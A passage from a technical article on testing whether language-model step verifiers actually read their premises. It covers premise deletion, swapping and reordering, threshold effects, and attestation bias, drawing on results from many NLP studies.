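These intervals assume that the steps are independent, but steps from the same entailment tree often share facts, so the true uncertainty is larger. Swapping five sets of premises into each of the 180 steps also doesn't produce 900 independent steps. The standard deviations that Elazar and colleagues report for MNLI, at most 0.6 points for their fine-tuned models, measure how much the result varies with the choice of replacement, not with the choice of examples.

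The 35% also needs correcting for altered steps that are valid by accident. McKenna and colleagues found that 9.6% of their randomly replaced premises still entailed the conclusion. If the same share applies here, about 17 of the 180 altered steps are valid. Assuming that the verifier accepts all of those, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.096}{1 - 0.096} \approx 0.28$$

with an interval of roughly 20% to 36% if the 9.6% is exact. This assumption is the kindest one to the verifier. If it had rejected all 17, the corrected rate would be 39%.

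Steps that were valid by accident could not explain the difference in acceptance rates between the groups. Even if all 17 valid steps had plausible conclusions and the verifier accepted every one, it would still have accepted 38 of the other 83 steps with plausible conclusions, or 46%, compared with 10% of the steps with implausible ones. Still, checking the altered steps is much better than relying on a rate from another dataset, because the tester can then leave out the valid ones.

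### Pointwise V-information

The score gap compares two outputs of one finished verifier. A related measure, pointwise V-information (PVI), compares two separately trained models. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced it to measure how difficult each example is for a given family of models, which the letter V stands for. They train one model on complete examples and another on the labels alone, with an empty string in place of every input. For an example with input $x$ and correct label $y$,

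$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

where $g'[x](y)$ is the probability that the model trained with inputs gives to the correct label, and $g[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability from the model trained without them. The unit is the bit. If the input raises the probability of the correct label from 0.3 to 0.9, the PVI is about 1.6 bits. A negative value means that the model would have done better to ignore the input, which can happen when the label is wrong.

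On SNLI's entailments, BERT, a small language model, gets an average of 1.19 bits of usable information from the premise and conclusion together, 0.57 from the conclusion alone, and 0.03 from the premise alone. The conclusion alone therefore provides nearly half as much usable information as the pair, which fits the high accuracy of conclusion-only models on SNLI. Both that accuracy and the 0.57 figure describe the dataset, not a finished verifier.

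Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to a premise-ablation test when they looked for individual words that reveal the label. Training a new model for every word was impractical, so they deleted each word from the input of a single trained model and measured how much the log-probability of the correct label fell. This is a score gap on a logarithmic scale, but it does not magnify changes in probability near 1 as log-odds do. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is only 0.03 bits.

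### ReCEval's step score

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, build the comparison with and without premises into the step score itself. Their system, ReCEval, measures how much the premises help a language model to write the conclusion. They fine-tune two copies of T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on correct reasoning chains. One copy learns to write the conclusion after reading the premises, and the other learns to write it with no premises at all. The step score is

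$$\log p(c \mid P) - \log p(c)$$

where $\log p(c \mid P)$ comes from the copy that sees the premises and $\log p(c)$ from the copy that doesn't. Each is an average over the words or word pieces of the conclusion, so that long conclusions are not at a disadvantage. A positive score counts as a sign that the step is correct. A commonplace conclusion is easy to write even without premises, so the subtraction removes much of the credit that it would get for plausibility.

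Prasad and colleagues planted errors in reasoning chains from EntailmentBank and measured how well the score separated flawed chains from sound ones. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.89 for hallucinations, where an irrelevant sentence replaced an intermediate conclusion, and 0.39 for swaps, where an intermediate conclusion changed places with its own premises. The best earlier metrics reached 0.62 and 0.22, respectively. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.89 means that a randomly chosen sound chain outscores a randomly chosen flawed one about 95% of the time, compared with about 70% for a correlation of 0.39.

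Both kinds of error alter the conclusion, so neither result shows how the score responds when only the premises change. The score also did badly on negated conclusions, such as "moon does not orbit earth", with a correlation of 0.14. This is probably because premises about moons and orbits make the negated sentence easier to generate too. An ordinary entailment classifier reached 0.86 on the same errors.

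The armor step with the premise about heat could cause the same trouble, because premises that mention armor, metal and conduction probably make "armor conducts electricity" easier to write without entailing it. The correlations were also much lower for errors that language models made themselves when solving grade-school math problems, at 0.28 for hallucinations and 0.25 for faulty logic.

A premise that merely repeats the conclusion is also a problem, because it makes the conclusion very easy to write. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem in explanations of answers. It replaces the empty baseline with a vacuous sentence that combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". An explanation scores above zero only if it supports the answer with something this sentence lacks. An explanation of a wrong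 answer can also score above zero, so Chen and colleagues treat the measure as a supplement to accuracy, not a replacement.

### Changes of threshold

A verifier's retained acceptance can fall just because it accepts fewer steps. Suppose the tester in the invented example raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Only 120 of the 180 original steps now pass, and the verifier still accepts 18 of those after the swap. No score has changed, so the premises have exactly as much influence as before, but retained acceptance has fallen from 35% to 15%, which looks like a large improvement in reading the premises. The verifier also now rejects 60 valid steps that it used to accept. A prompt that tells the verifier to be strict can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice because the scores fall while the threshold stays the same.

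Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, observed such an effect in models that check scientific claims against evidence. They wrote false claims whose most prominent part the evidence supports and whose error lies in a less prominent part. A model that checks only the prominent part will accept them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these claims better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it also rejected more of the true ones:

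| Evidence | Model | True claims accepted | Misleading false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial reports | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| Clinical trial reports | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Scientific charts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 60.6% |
| Scientific charts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 83.1% |

The average of the two percentages is almost the same for both models, at 80% and 81% on the trial reports and 68% for each on the charts.

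Liu and colleagues then gave Gemini four other prompts. In the most lenient, they told it to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. In the strictest, they told it to list every part of the claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supports them all. They plotted the results on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. Gemini's results fell on a single smooth curve, and Claude's result lay on it too. With stricter prompts, Gemini caught more misleading claims but also rejected more true ones. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on misleading claims didn't avoid this trade-off, because the model mostly learned to reject more claims.

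Liu and colleagues conclude that model families differ in their thresholds and not in reasoning ability. Their results don't support so broad a conclusion, because the shared curve is based on only two models. GPT-4o mini rejected 73.4% of misleading claims about clinical trials, about as many as Gemini, but accepted only 71.3% of the true ones. Changing the threshold would not make those two models equal. Verifiers can differ in threshold or in reasoning ability, so a test has to distinguish the two.

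A shift in threshold might also explain a result from Elazar and colleagues. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 changed 93% of its answers on MNLI when they replaced part of the input. With three sets of examples, it changed only 62%, although its ordinary accuracy had improved. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, but the share of changed answers would also have fallen if the examples had made it less likely to answer "neutral".

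The simplest safeguard is to set each verifier's threshold so that all of them accept the same share of valid original steps, say 90%, and then compare how many altered steps they accept. The full ROC curve makes this comparison at every threshold. The log-odds gap offers partial protection. It stays the same if a prompt lowers every log-odds score by the same amount, but it grows if a verifier becomes more confident on all steps without ranking them any better. Neither change affects the ROC curve, which depends only on how the verifier ranks the steps.

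## Deleting premises

The simplest way to alter a step is to remove premises. A tester can delete all of them, delete one at a time, or replace a premise with a neutral sentence. How far the verifier's score should fall depends on whether the step needed the removed premises.

### How far the score should fall

Deleting both premises from the armor step leaves no support for "armor conducts electricity", so the step score should fall close to 0. The only exception is a conclusion that is true by definition, such as "metal armor is made of metal", which needs no premises.

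Deleting premises one at a time gives a separate result for each. Without "metal conducts electricity", the step has no rule about metal. Without "armor is made of metal", nothing connects armor to that rule. Either deletion breaks the step, so each should bring the score below the acceptance threshold. The score need not fall to 0, because the remaining premise may still partly support the conclusion.

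The deletion that leaves only "Metal conducts electricity" is the harder test. That premise shares two words with the conclusion, so a verifier that only looks for shared words may still accept the step.

Replacing a deleted premise with a neutral sentence keeps the number of premises the same. The neutral sentence adds no support, so the score should be about the same as if the premise were simply deleted.

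Weir and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4 includes worked examples very similar to these steps. The examples are about a suit of armor, and each has a score from 1 to 5 for how fully the premises support the conclusion. Steps that score 4 or 5 count as valid.

| Premises given for "a suit of armor conducts electricity" | Score |
|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | 5 |
| An item conducts electricity if its material does; metal conducts electricity | 3 |
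| A suit of armor is made of iron; iron is a metal | 2 |
| A suit of armor is made of iron; iron is a metal; conductivity is measured in siemens per meter | 2 |

The second step lacks the fact that armor is metal, and the third lacks the rule that metal conducts. The fourth replaces the rule with a true but useless sentence and scores no better than the third. All three incomplete steps fail. Removing the fact lowers the score less than removing the rule, although either omission makes the step logically invalid.

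### Premises that a step can spare

If the score stays the same after a premise is deleted, the verifier is at fault only if the step needed that premise. For example, if the armor step also contained the premise "armor cannot be punctured", which it does not need, a good verifier should give the same score with or without it.

Weir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dispensable premises, irrelevant and redundant. A premise is irrelevant if, considered apart from the other premises, removing it doesn't change how strongly the conclusion follows. For example, "armor cannot be punctured" is irrelevant to conductivity. A premise is redundant if removing it changes nothing while the other premises stay in place. "A suit of armor is a metal object" is relevant to conductivity, but redundant if "armor is made of metal" is also a premise.

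Their claim that an irrelevant premise is redundant by definition holds only if support comes in degrees. In strict logic, neither of the two original armor premises entails anything about armor's conductivity by itself, so removing either in isolation changes nothing. Both would count as irrelevant, yet the step needs both. The annotation guidelines avoid this problem by asking whether any argument for the conclusion, however pedantic, would need the premise.

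In the RDTE dataset, 49% of the steps had at least one premise that annotators rated irrelevant, and 36% had at least one they rated redundant. Since the second figure is lower, some irrelevant premises must not have been rated redundant, probably because the guidelines have annotators rate redundancy by whether a premise repeats information from the others. In the prompt's examples, the sentence about siemens gets the lowest mark for relevance but the best mark for redundancy, because it doesn't help the step but repeats nothing. A deletion test has to allow for both irrelevant and redundant premises. Depending on how often the two occur in the same step, between 49% and 85% of RDTE's steps contain a premise that could be deleted with little or no effect.

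These figures cover all of RDTE, and Weir and colleagues judged nearly three quarters of its steps invalid. A deletion test starts from valid steps, which should have fewer unnecessary premises, because under the guidelines a step with a clearly irrelevant premise can score at most 3. But a step scores 4 if two premises prove the conclusion and a third is redundant.

Deleting one premise at a time can also fail as a test when the premises are redundant. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Emma can enter a vault if she passes a PIN check, passes a fingerprint check or has a security escort. Seven premises cover the three routes. Deleting any one premise leaves at least one route open, so a verifier is right to accept the conclusion after each deletion.

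Wu and colleagues define a minimal support as a set of premises $S$ that entails the conclusion $G$ although no smaller part of it does:

$$S \vdash G \quad \text{and} \quad S' \nvdash G \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

The two premises about the escort form a minimal support, and so do the two premises of the armor step. If the tester first trims each step to a minimal support, deleting any one premise should make the step invalid.

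In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. The evidence corresponds to the premises and the claim to the conclusion. The researchers deleted whole sentences or optional phrases from the evidence, keeping the text grammatical, and asked people whether the remaining evidence was still enough. The table covers 1,000 cases in which all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient.

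| What the researchers deleted | Cases | People agreed it was still sufficient | People said it was insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence | 400 | 125 | 275 |
| A phrase within a sentence | 600 | 445 | 155 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 430 |

More than half of the unchanged verdicts were correct, because the deleted text was either irrelevant to the claim (524 cases) or repeated in the remaining text (46 cases). Counting every unchanged verdict as a fault would have more than doubled the number of faults.

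When a sentence was deleted, the closest equivalent to deleting a premise, 69% of the unchanged verdicts were wrong. The share was highest, at 78%, on HoVer, a dataset whose claims depend on facts from several Wikipedia articles. Atanasova and colleagues chose only cases where the verdict stayed the same, so these percentages measure how often an unchanged verdict was wrong. They are not retained acceptance, because they don't measure how often the models failed to change a verdict.

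### What the experiments found

The same models seldom raised false alarms. In another 1,000 cases, all three switched to "not enough information" after the deletion, and people agreed with them in 972. The models detected 63% of the deletions of needed date modifiers, but only 21% for adverbial modifiers, such as "heavily" in "heavily revised". So the models made some use of the evidence, but Atanasova and colleagues suspect that where they failed, they were relying on patterns in the claims or on knowledge from pretraining.

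Those models are small and several years old, but larger ones have trouble with missing evidence too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues in which large models tended to answer questions rather than abstain when the text they were given was insufficient. It also reports that in a recent fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was missing or contradictory.

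*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models read worked solutions and judged whether the answers followed. When the researchers deleted a required computational step, the judges still passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones, so the deletion hardly affected its verdicts.

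The verifier flagged 29.3% of solutions into which the researchers had inserted a fabricated fact, so it was not approving everything. An inserted falsehood appears in the text, but spotting an omission requires working out what the solution should have contained.

The researchers do not treat these pass rates as proof of bad judgment. A reader can often redo a missing calculation from the numbers around it, and the answer then follows. A missing premise usually can't be recovered this way. Nobody can derive "metal conducts electricity" from "armor is made of metal", so a verifier that accepts the shortened armor step must get the rule from somewhere else.

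Wu and colleagues describe a case closer to premise deletion. A language model, QwQ-32B, had to prove that something was controlled. It cited that the thing was operational and had dispensers, but left out the rule that anything with both properties is controlled. Their checker, which uses a language model to translate each step into formal logic and then runs the theorem prover Prover9 on the translation, rejected the step, but the language models acting as judges accepted it.

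They call this a systematic bias towards filling in gaps, but they give only this one case and no rate. The judges agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps, and the formal checker did on 98% to 99%, but we can't work out the rate from these figures because the disagreements include errors in the other direction. In one, a judge rejected a valid step because the step compressed several logical moves into one.

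The omitted rule was also among the premises of the original problem, so the judges may have taken it from there and overlooked the missing citation. Alternatively, they may have been swayed by a plausible conclusion. Wu and colleagues allow for both explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would have to remove the rule from everything the judge can see.

### The empty premise field

A verifier trained only on complete steps may give an arbitrary score to a step whose premises have all been deleted, so a low score is as doubtful as a high one. Elazar and colleagues raised this objection about partial inputs in general. If the training data did contain empty fields, the verifier may have learned to reject them without learning to judge premises.

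Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) produced this behavior in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They trained fact-checking models on data in which every "not enough information" example had a fixed marker in place of evidence. Then they tested the models on examples with such markers and on examples with passages that were related to the claim but didn't settle it. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the "not enough information" label.

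| Model | Marker in place of evidence | Related but insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, trained on the marker | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without further training | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the marker | 1.000 | 0.054 |

The three small models gave the same result in all five training runs. They were also confident in their wrong answers on the hard passages. On 54 of these that people had checked, DeBERTa gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.013. Qwen, a larger model, did well on the hard passages until training on the marker eliminated that ability.

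Qiu and colleagues also ran a test on HoVer that removed only one required fact from the evidence. A model trained on the marker scored 1.000 when the marker replaced all the evidence and 0.000 when one required fact was missing. No one had checked these examples by hand, so a few may still have contained enough evidence, but that could hardly explain a score of zero. A test that only replaced all the evidence would have given this model a perfect score. Qiu and colleagues recommend keeping the marker as a control for such shortcuts and never counting success on it as evidence of competence.

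A neutral filler meets part of the objection because the field is no longer empty, but "No information is available" is itself a marker, close to an instruction to reject the step. A sentence on a different subject can also reveal the answer. When Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa with unrelated passages as its "not enough information" examples, it recognised only 22% of the 54 hard passages, which suggests that it had mostly learned to detect a change of topic. A better filler stays on topic without supporting the step, as the sentence about siemens does.

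A filler might influence the score by itself, which is why Atanasova and colleagues deleted words without replacing them. A tester can check for this influence by adding the filler to the complete step, where it should leave the score almost unchanged.

Deleting a single premise avoids most of the problem, since the verifier still has real premises to read. It works best on steps with three premises, because the two that remain are a normal number. EntailmentBank's steps typically have two, and for a verifier trained on them, a single premise may be almost as unusual as none. For two-premise steps, the tester can replace the deleted premise with an on-topic filler. If the score stays high both with and without the filler, the unusual form of the input probably doesn't explain it.

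### Strict and lenient readings of a gap

The other objection is that people leave premises unsaid in ordinary reasoning. Few people would call it invalid to argue that armor conducts electricity because it is made of metal. On this lenient view, a verifier can reasonably accept the shortened step, but on the strict view it should reject the step because the conclusion must follow from the stated premises alone.

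There is a good case for the lenient view. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) point out in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* that EntailmentBank often includes trivial premises such as "Green is a color". A verifier that rejected every step missing such a premise would reject most of what people write.

Mathematicians make the same allowance. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model split a proof into small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check them one by one. When the checker rejects a module, it must assign the problem to one of these classes:

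- a genuine gap, where the missing justification would take a substantive new argument;
- an acceptable elision, where the justification is missing but the step is correct, and is either obvious to an expert or needs no explicit justification;
- a local repair, where the stated justification is wrong but a small amount of work would fix it.

A second model, the calibrator, then decides which complaints count. It is instructed to be "strict but not pedantic", and the user can adjust how strict it is. When Barkallah and colleagues told the calibrator to treat every complaint as genuine, the system did worse at locating errors in competition mathematics than a plain language-model judge. Mistakes in rewriting the proofs probably caused some of the false complaints, but the result still suggests that checking too literally makes it harder to locate real errors.

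However, "acceptable elision" doesn't transfer well to steps about the everyday world. The category requires the step to be correct, and in mathematics an expert can usually reconstruct an obvious step from definitions and known theorems. "Armor conducts electricity" is also correct and obvious, so a verifier that allowed gaps for those reasons would accept the armor step even with the premise about heat.

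Leniency also needs a limit on what the reader may supply, which Sprague and colleagues show is hard to set. They delete a premise from an entailment tree and have a system infer it from the remaining premises and the conclusion. The system can trivially solve the task by assuming the conclusion itself, and they found no easy way to rule this out. Lenient verifiers have the same problem, because a verifier that may add anything it believes can add a conclusion it believes and accept the step whatever the premises are.

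Under Weir and colleagues' rules, a step can still score 4 if it lacks only a fact that a 10-year-old would infer in the context of the question. If a 10-year-old would not infer it, the step can score at most 3. A stricter rule caps any step with only one useful premise at 3, so a two-premise step that loses either premise fails, however well known the missing fact is. That rule suits a system that builds proofs by breaking each conclusion into several simpler claims, but it doesn't determine what a reasonable reader would accept.

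A verifier could also report the gap instead of silently accepting or rejecting it. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes out the unstated premises that a chain of reasoning needs, and a judge model then decides whether each is acceptable. For the shortened armor step, the language model could add "metal conducts electricity", and the judge would presumably approve. The user can at least see what was added. But if the language model added "armor conducts electricity" instead, a judge that checks only for common sense might approve that too.

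*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that solve problems. It scores a model higher for asking for a missing premise or giving a conditional answer than for merely refusing, and it penalises unsupported definite answers. A verifier's equivalent of a conditional answer would be "valid if metal conducts electricity".

The strict reading is more useful for a deletion test, because a verifier that may restore the deleted premise has nothing left to check. But the instructions have to specify that reading. The prompt that Clark and colleagues used for BaRDa, which Weir and colleagues reprint, instructs the model to imagine a world in which the given facts are true, but doesn't specify whether it may use other facts. A model that accepts a step with a missing premise under that prompt may be interpreting it reasonably. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* therefore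 calls for an explicit instruction to check that nothing is missing, along with control examples known to be invalid.

It can also help to delete a premise that readers couldn't supply from general knowledge. In an invented example, a museum's suit of armor is made of steel and the museum keeps all its steel objects on the ground floor, so the suit of armor is on the ground floor. Without the second premise, even a lenient verifier should reject the step. But heavy exhibits often stand on the ground floor, so a verifier that scores plausibility may well accept it. Some of RDTE's steps would suit this test because they come from questions about obscure facts, such as an actor's year of birth.

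## Swapping and shuffling premises

A tester can also keep every premise field filled but change its contents or arrangement. Researchers call three such changes "shuffling", although a good verifier should respond differently to each. The table shows each change applied to the armor step.

| Change | Premises given for "armor conducts electricity" | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering whole premises | Metal conducts electricity; armor is made of metal | Stay the same |
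| Swapping in the premises of another step | A rabbit is an animal; animals need food | Fall close to 0 |
| Scrambling the words inside each premise | Metal of made armor is; electricity metal conducts | No single right outcome |

A verifier that ignores its premises gives the same score whether they are reordered or swapped, so it passes the reordering test perfectly but fails the swap test. "Robust to shuffling" can therefore describe a strength or a flaw, depending on whether the tester reordered the premises or swapped them.

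### Reordering whole premises

Premises support a conclusion jointly, so their order should not matter unless one depends on another, as "she then fell asleep" depends on "Ana took a pill". A tester can safely reorder self-contained facts such as "steel is a metal".

A step with two premises has only one other order, but longer steps have many. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) measures how far a new order departs from the original with Kendall's tau:

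$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of premises that keep their relative order and $D$ is the number that reverse it. The original order has a tau of 1 and a complete reversal has −1. Moving the last of three premises to the front keeps one pair and reverses two, so tau is −1/3.

Language models' answers often depend on the order of the premises when they should not. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from one general and one specific premise. On one type of inference, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% correct when the specific premise came first, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the tested models commit significantly fewer fallacies, an effect that psychologists also observe in people.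 A verifier with this sensitivity might accept an invalid step in one order and reject it in the other.

Premise order affects some newer models less. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points on problems about relative position (in front of or behind). Fully rewriting the premises, which includes converse phrasing such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. But *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that order still had a significant effect on reasoning models that had to decide whether a set of logical clauses can all be true at once. For one family of problems, a random order helped, probably because the original order grouped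 clauses in a misleading way.

Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that when irrelevant premises were added, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly moved. Comparing the answers to each problem with and without the added premises reveals these changes.

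The result of shuffling the premises measures the noise in the verifier's score. If reordering typically moves a score by 0.1, a gap of 0.1 after a swap is no evidence that the verifier read the premises. Yang and colleagues shuffled the premises before giving them to their verifier, which should make it less sensitive to order.

### Swapping premises between steps

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, tested two SNLI models after "permuting premises". They paired each conclusion with the intact premise of a different item, rather than scrambling the words within a premise, and measured accuracy against the original labels.

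ESIM, a model that compares the two sentences word by word, fell from 88% to 40.5% accuracy. A simpler model, which compresses each sentence separately before comparing them, fell from 70% to 50%. Because SNLI's three labels are about equally common, Tan and colleagues expected a model that got no clues from the conclusions to score about 33%. Both models scored higher, which they took as a sign that both relied on such clues, the simpler one more heavily.

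Some of the excess may come from models reading the new premises correctly, though. SNLI's entailed conclusions tend to be vague, like "some humans walking", so a random photo caption will sometimes entail them too. A model that correctly labels such a pair as entailment will repeat the original label and appear to ignore the premise. Checking the new pairs by hand would have distinguished correct reading from ignoring the premise.

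McKenna and colleagues used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and conclusion each connect the same two named things with one predicate. They replaced only the premise's predicate, using a random one that suited the same types of things so that the sentence still sounded natural. For example, in a sentence about a medicine and a disease, "is indicated for patients with" might become "does not cure".

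In this test, the models were about twice as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they judged the conclusion to be true. The ratios were 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% of the altered items whose conclusions it judged to be true and 18.8% of the others.

The manual check found that 86.6% of the altered items were invalid, 9.6% were still valid and 3.8% were undecided. The valid items are unlikely to explain the difference. Assuming groups of equal size, the rates for the remaining items would be about 27% and 19% even if GPT-3.5 accepted all the valid items and labeled their conclusions true.

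Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Its acceptance rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio between them stayed at 2.2. The effect was much like raising its acceptance threshold slightly.

### When belief and label disagree

McKenna and colleagues also measured how much the bias hurts performance on the unaltered premises. They split the items by whether the model's belief about the conclusion agreed with the correct label. "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube" is an easy case, because the conclusion is a known fact and the inference is valid. The reverse, "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", also ends in a known fact, but the inference is invalid because a company can own another without having bought it.

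The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for accepting an item varies. Precision is the share of accepted items that are valid, and recall is the share of valid items that the model accepts. McKenna and colleagues rescaled the area so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. In the masked version, they replaced names with labels such as "location X".

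| Model | Original names, belief agrees with label | Original names, belief opposes label | Masked names, belief agrees | Masked names, belief opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With the original names, GPT-3.5 did very well on the easier items but little better than guessing on the hard ones, which made up 837 of the 1,784 items in its test. Masking the names narrowed the difference for every model, probably because a model has no stored facts about "location X". But GPT-3.5 still did poorly on the hard items.

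Memory also accounted for some of the correct answers. Changing the names in these items does not affect whether the conclusion follows, but GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid items with their original names and only 75.7% with masked names. When McKenna and colleagues inserted random well-known names, producing premises like "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith", it recognised 55.3%. With obscure names, it recognised 66.5%.

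Masking makes another shortcut more visible, which is a drawback for testers. Valid inferences often run from a rarer expression to a more common one, as from "consists chiefly of" to "contains". With masked names and random predicates, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly report an entailment when the premise's predicate was the rarer of the two. A verifier that uses this shortcut responds to its premises, so swapping them will often change its score even though it isn't judging whether the conclusion follows.

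The strength of the attestation bias varied by model and dataset. On RTE-1, which has longer and more varied sentences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when the bias favored the wrong label, while GPT-3.5's fell from 84.6 to 47.5. Results on one dataset are not enough to establish how biased a verifier will be on another.

### Repeats on newer models

The 2023 models are now far out of date, but later models have shown the same bias. McKenna and colleagues ran a small test on GPT-4, using a majority vote of the other three models to decide which conclusions were true. GPT-4 beat the best random baseline by 14.8 points of F1 when the vote agreed with the labels, and by 5.6 points when it did not.

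*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* repeated the Levy/Holt comparison in 2024 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B. The rescaled areas fell from 82.0 and 81.1 to essentially 0. Masking the names raised them only to 0.5 and 2.4, a much smaller increase than in the 2023 experiment. The prompts contained no worked examples, which may explain part of this, since McKenna and colleagues had also found models much weaker without them.

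*Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) most closely repeats the random-predicate swap. It measures how much more often the model wrongly accepts conclusions it judges true than conclusions it does not. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 |
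| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 |

The same subtraction gives 22.5 points for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment, so these models were about as biased, although the prompts and scoring differed somewhat. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in all four models but made each slightly worse at telling valid from invalid items on the unaltered Levy/Holt data.

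*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) provides less direct support for the same conclusion. It reports that language models often kept a definite verdict on a claim after the researchers removed the evidence. It also reports a 73.3% overlap between the neurons active when a model used evidence and those active when it answered from memory. The overlap proves little by itself, because any two ways of judging the same claim would share much of their processing. The unchanged verdicts are better evidence that knowledge from training still interferes. How much it interferes in the strongest current models is less certain, since the largest model that Cheng and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

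### Why passing a random swap proves little

A verifier that still accepts a step after a random premise swap is clearly not working properly. Rejecting the step is much weaker evidence that it works, because the new premises are usually on a different topic and the verifier could reject the step for that reason alone.

Yang and colleagues used a dataset that other researchers had built from EntailmentBank by pairing the facts for one question with the hypothesis of another. The mismatched pairs had so few words in common that matching words was enough to detect them, and a simple RoBERTa classifier trained to do so was right almost 100% of the time. Yang and colleagues' own system, which judged each hypothesis by the best proof it could find, did worse. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.82 on one version of the task and 0.91 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The comparison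 is uneven because their system had seen only valid hypotheses in training.

A verifier that accepts a step whenever premises and conclusion share enough words would therefore pass tests that swap in random premises, and most deletion tests that empty the premise field. The remedy is to choose replacements that match the original premises in topic, names and wording. The table shows how this prevents the verifier from passing on word overlap alone for the armor step.

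| Replacement premises | Words of "armor conducts electricity" that they contain |
|---|---|
| A rabbit is an animal; animals need food | None |
| Copper is a metal; copper conducts electricity | "Conducts", "electricity" |
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts heat | "Armor", "conducts" |
| Some armor is made of leather; metal conducts electricity | All three |

None of these pairs entails the conclusion. The pair about leather contains every word of the conclusion, as the original premises do, so a verifier cannot reject it by counting shared words. It has to detect that nothing connects the armor to the metal.

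A tester can find such replacements by searching a collection of facts for sentences with similar wording, as Yang and colleagues did to make some of their invalid training steps. The random-predicate swap of McKenna and colleagues achieves part of the same aim because it keeps both names in the premise. Matching names alone isn't enough if the predicate has more than one sense. For example, a person can run a company or run software, and the two senses support different conclusions. McKenna and colleagues therefore also matched the types of things named.

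The more closely a replacement premise resembles the original, the more likely it is to support the conclusion, so relabelling the altered steps by hand matters even more than after a random swap.

Both kinds of swap are worth running and reporting separately. Suppose a verifier still accepts 3% of steps after a random swap and 40% after a matched one. It evidently uses the premises to check the topic, but often fails to check whether they support the conclusion. A single average over all swaps would hide this, and a tester could improve it just by adding more random swaps. The same applies to tests of reward models that pair a solution with an unrelated question.

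### Scrambling the words inside a premise

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues scrambled the words of both premise and conclusion so that no word kept its position. One scrambled premise began "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats". They made 100 scrambled versions of each pair and gave them to models trained on normal text.

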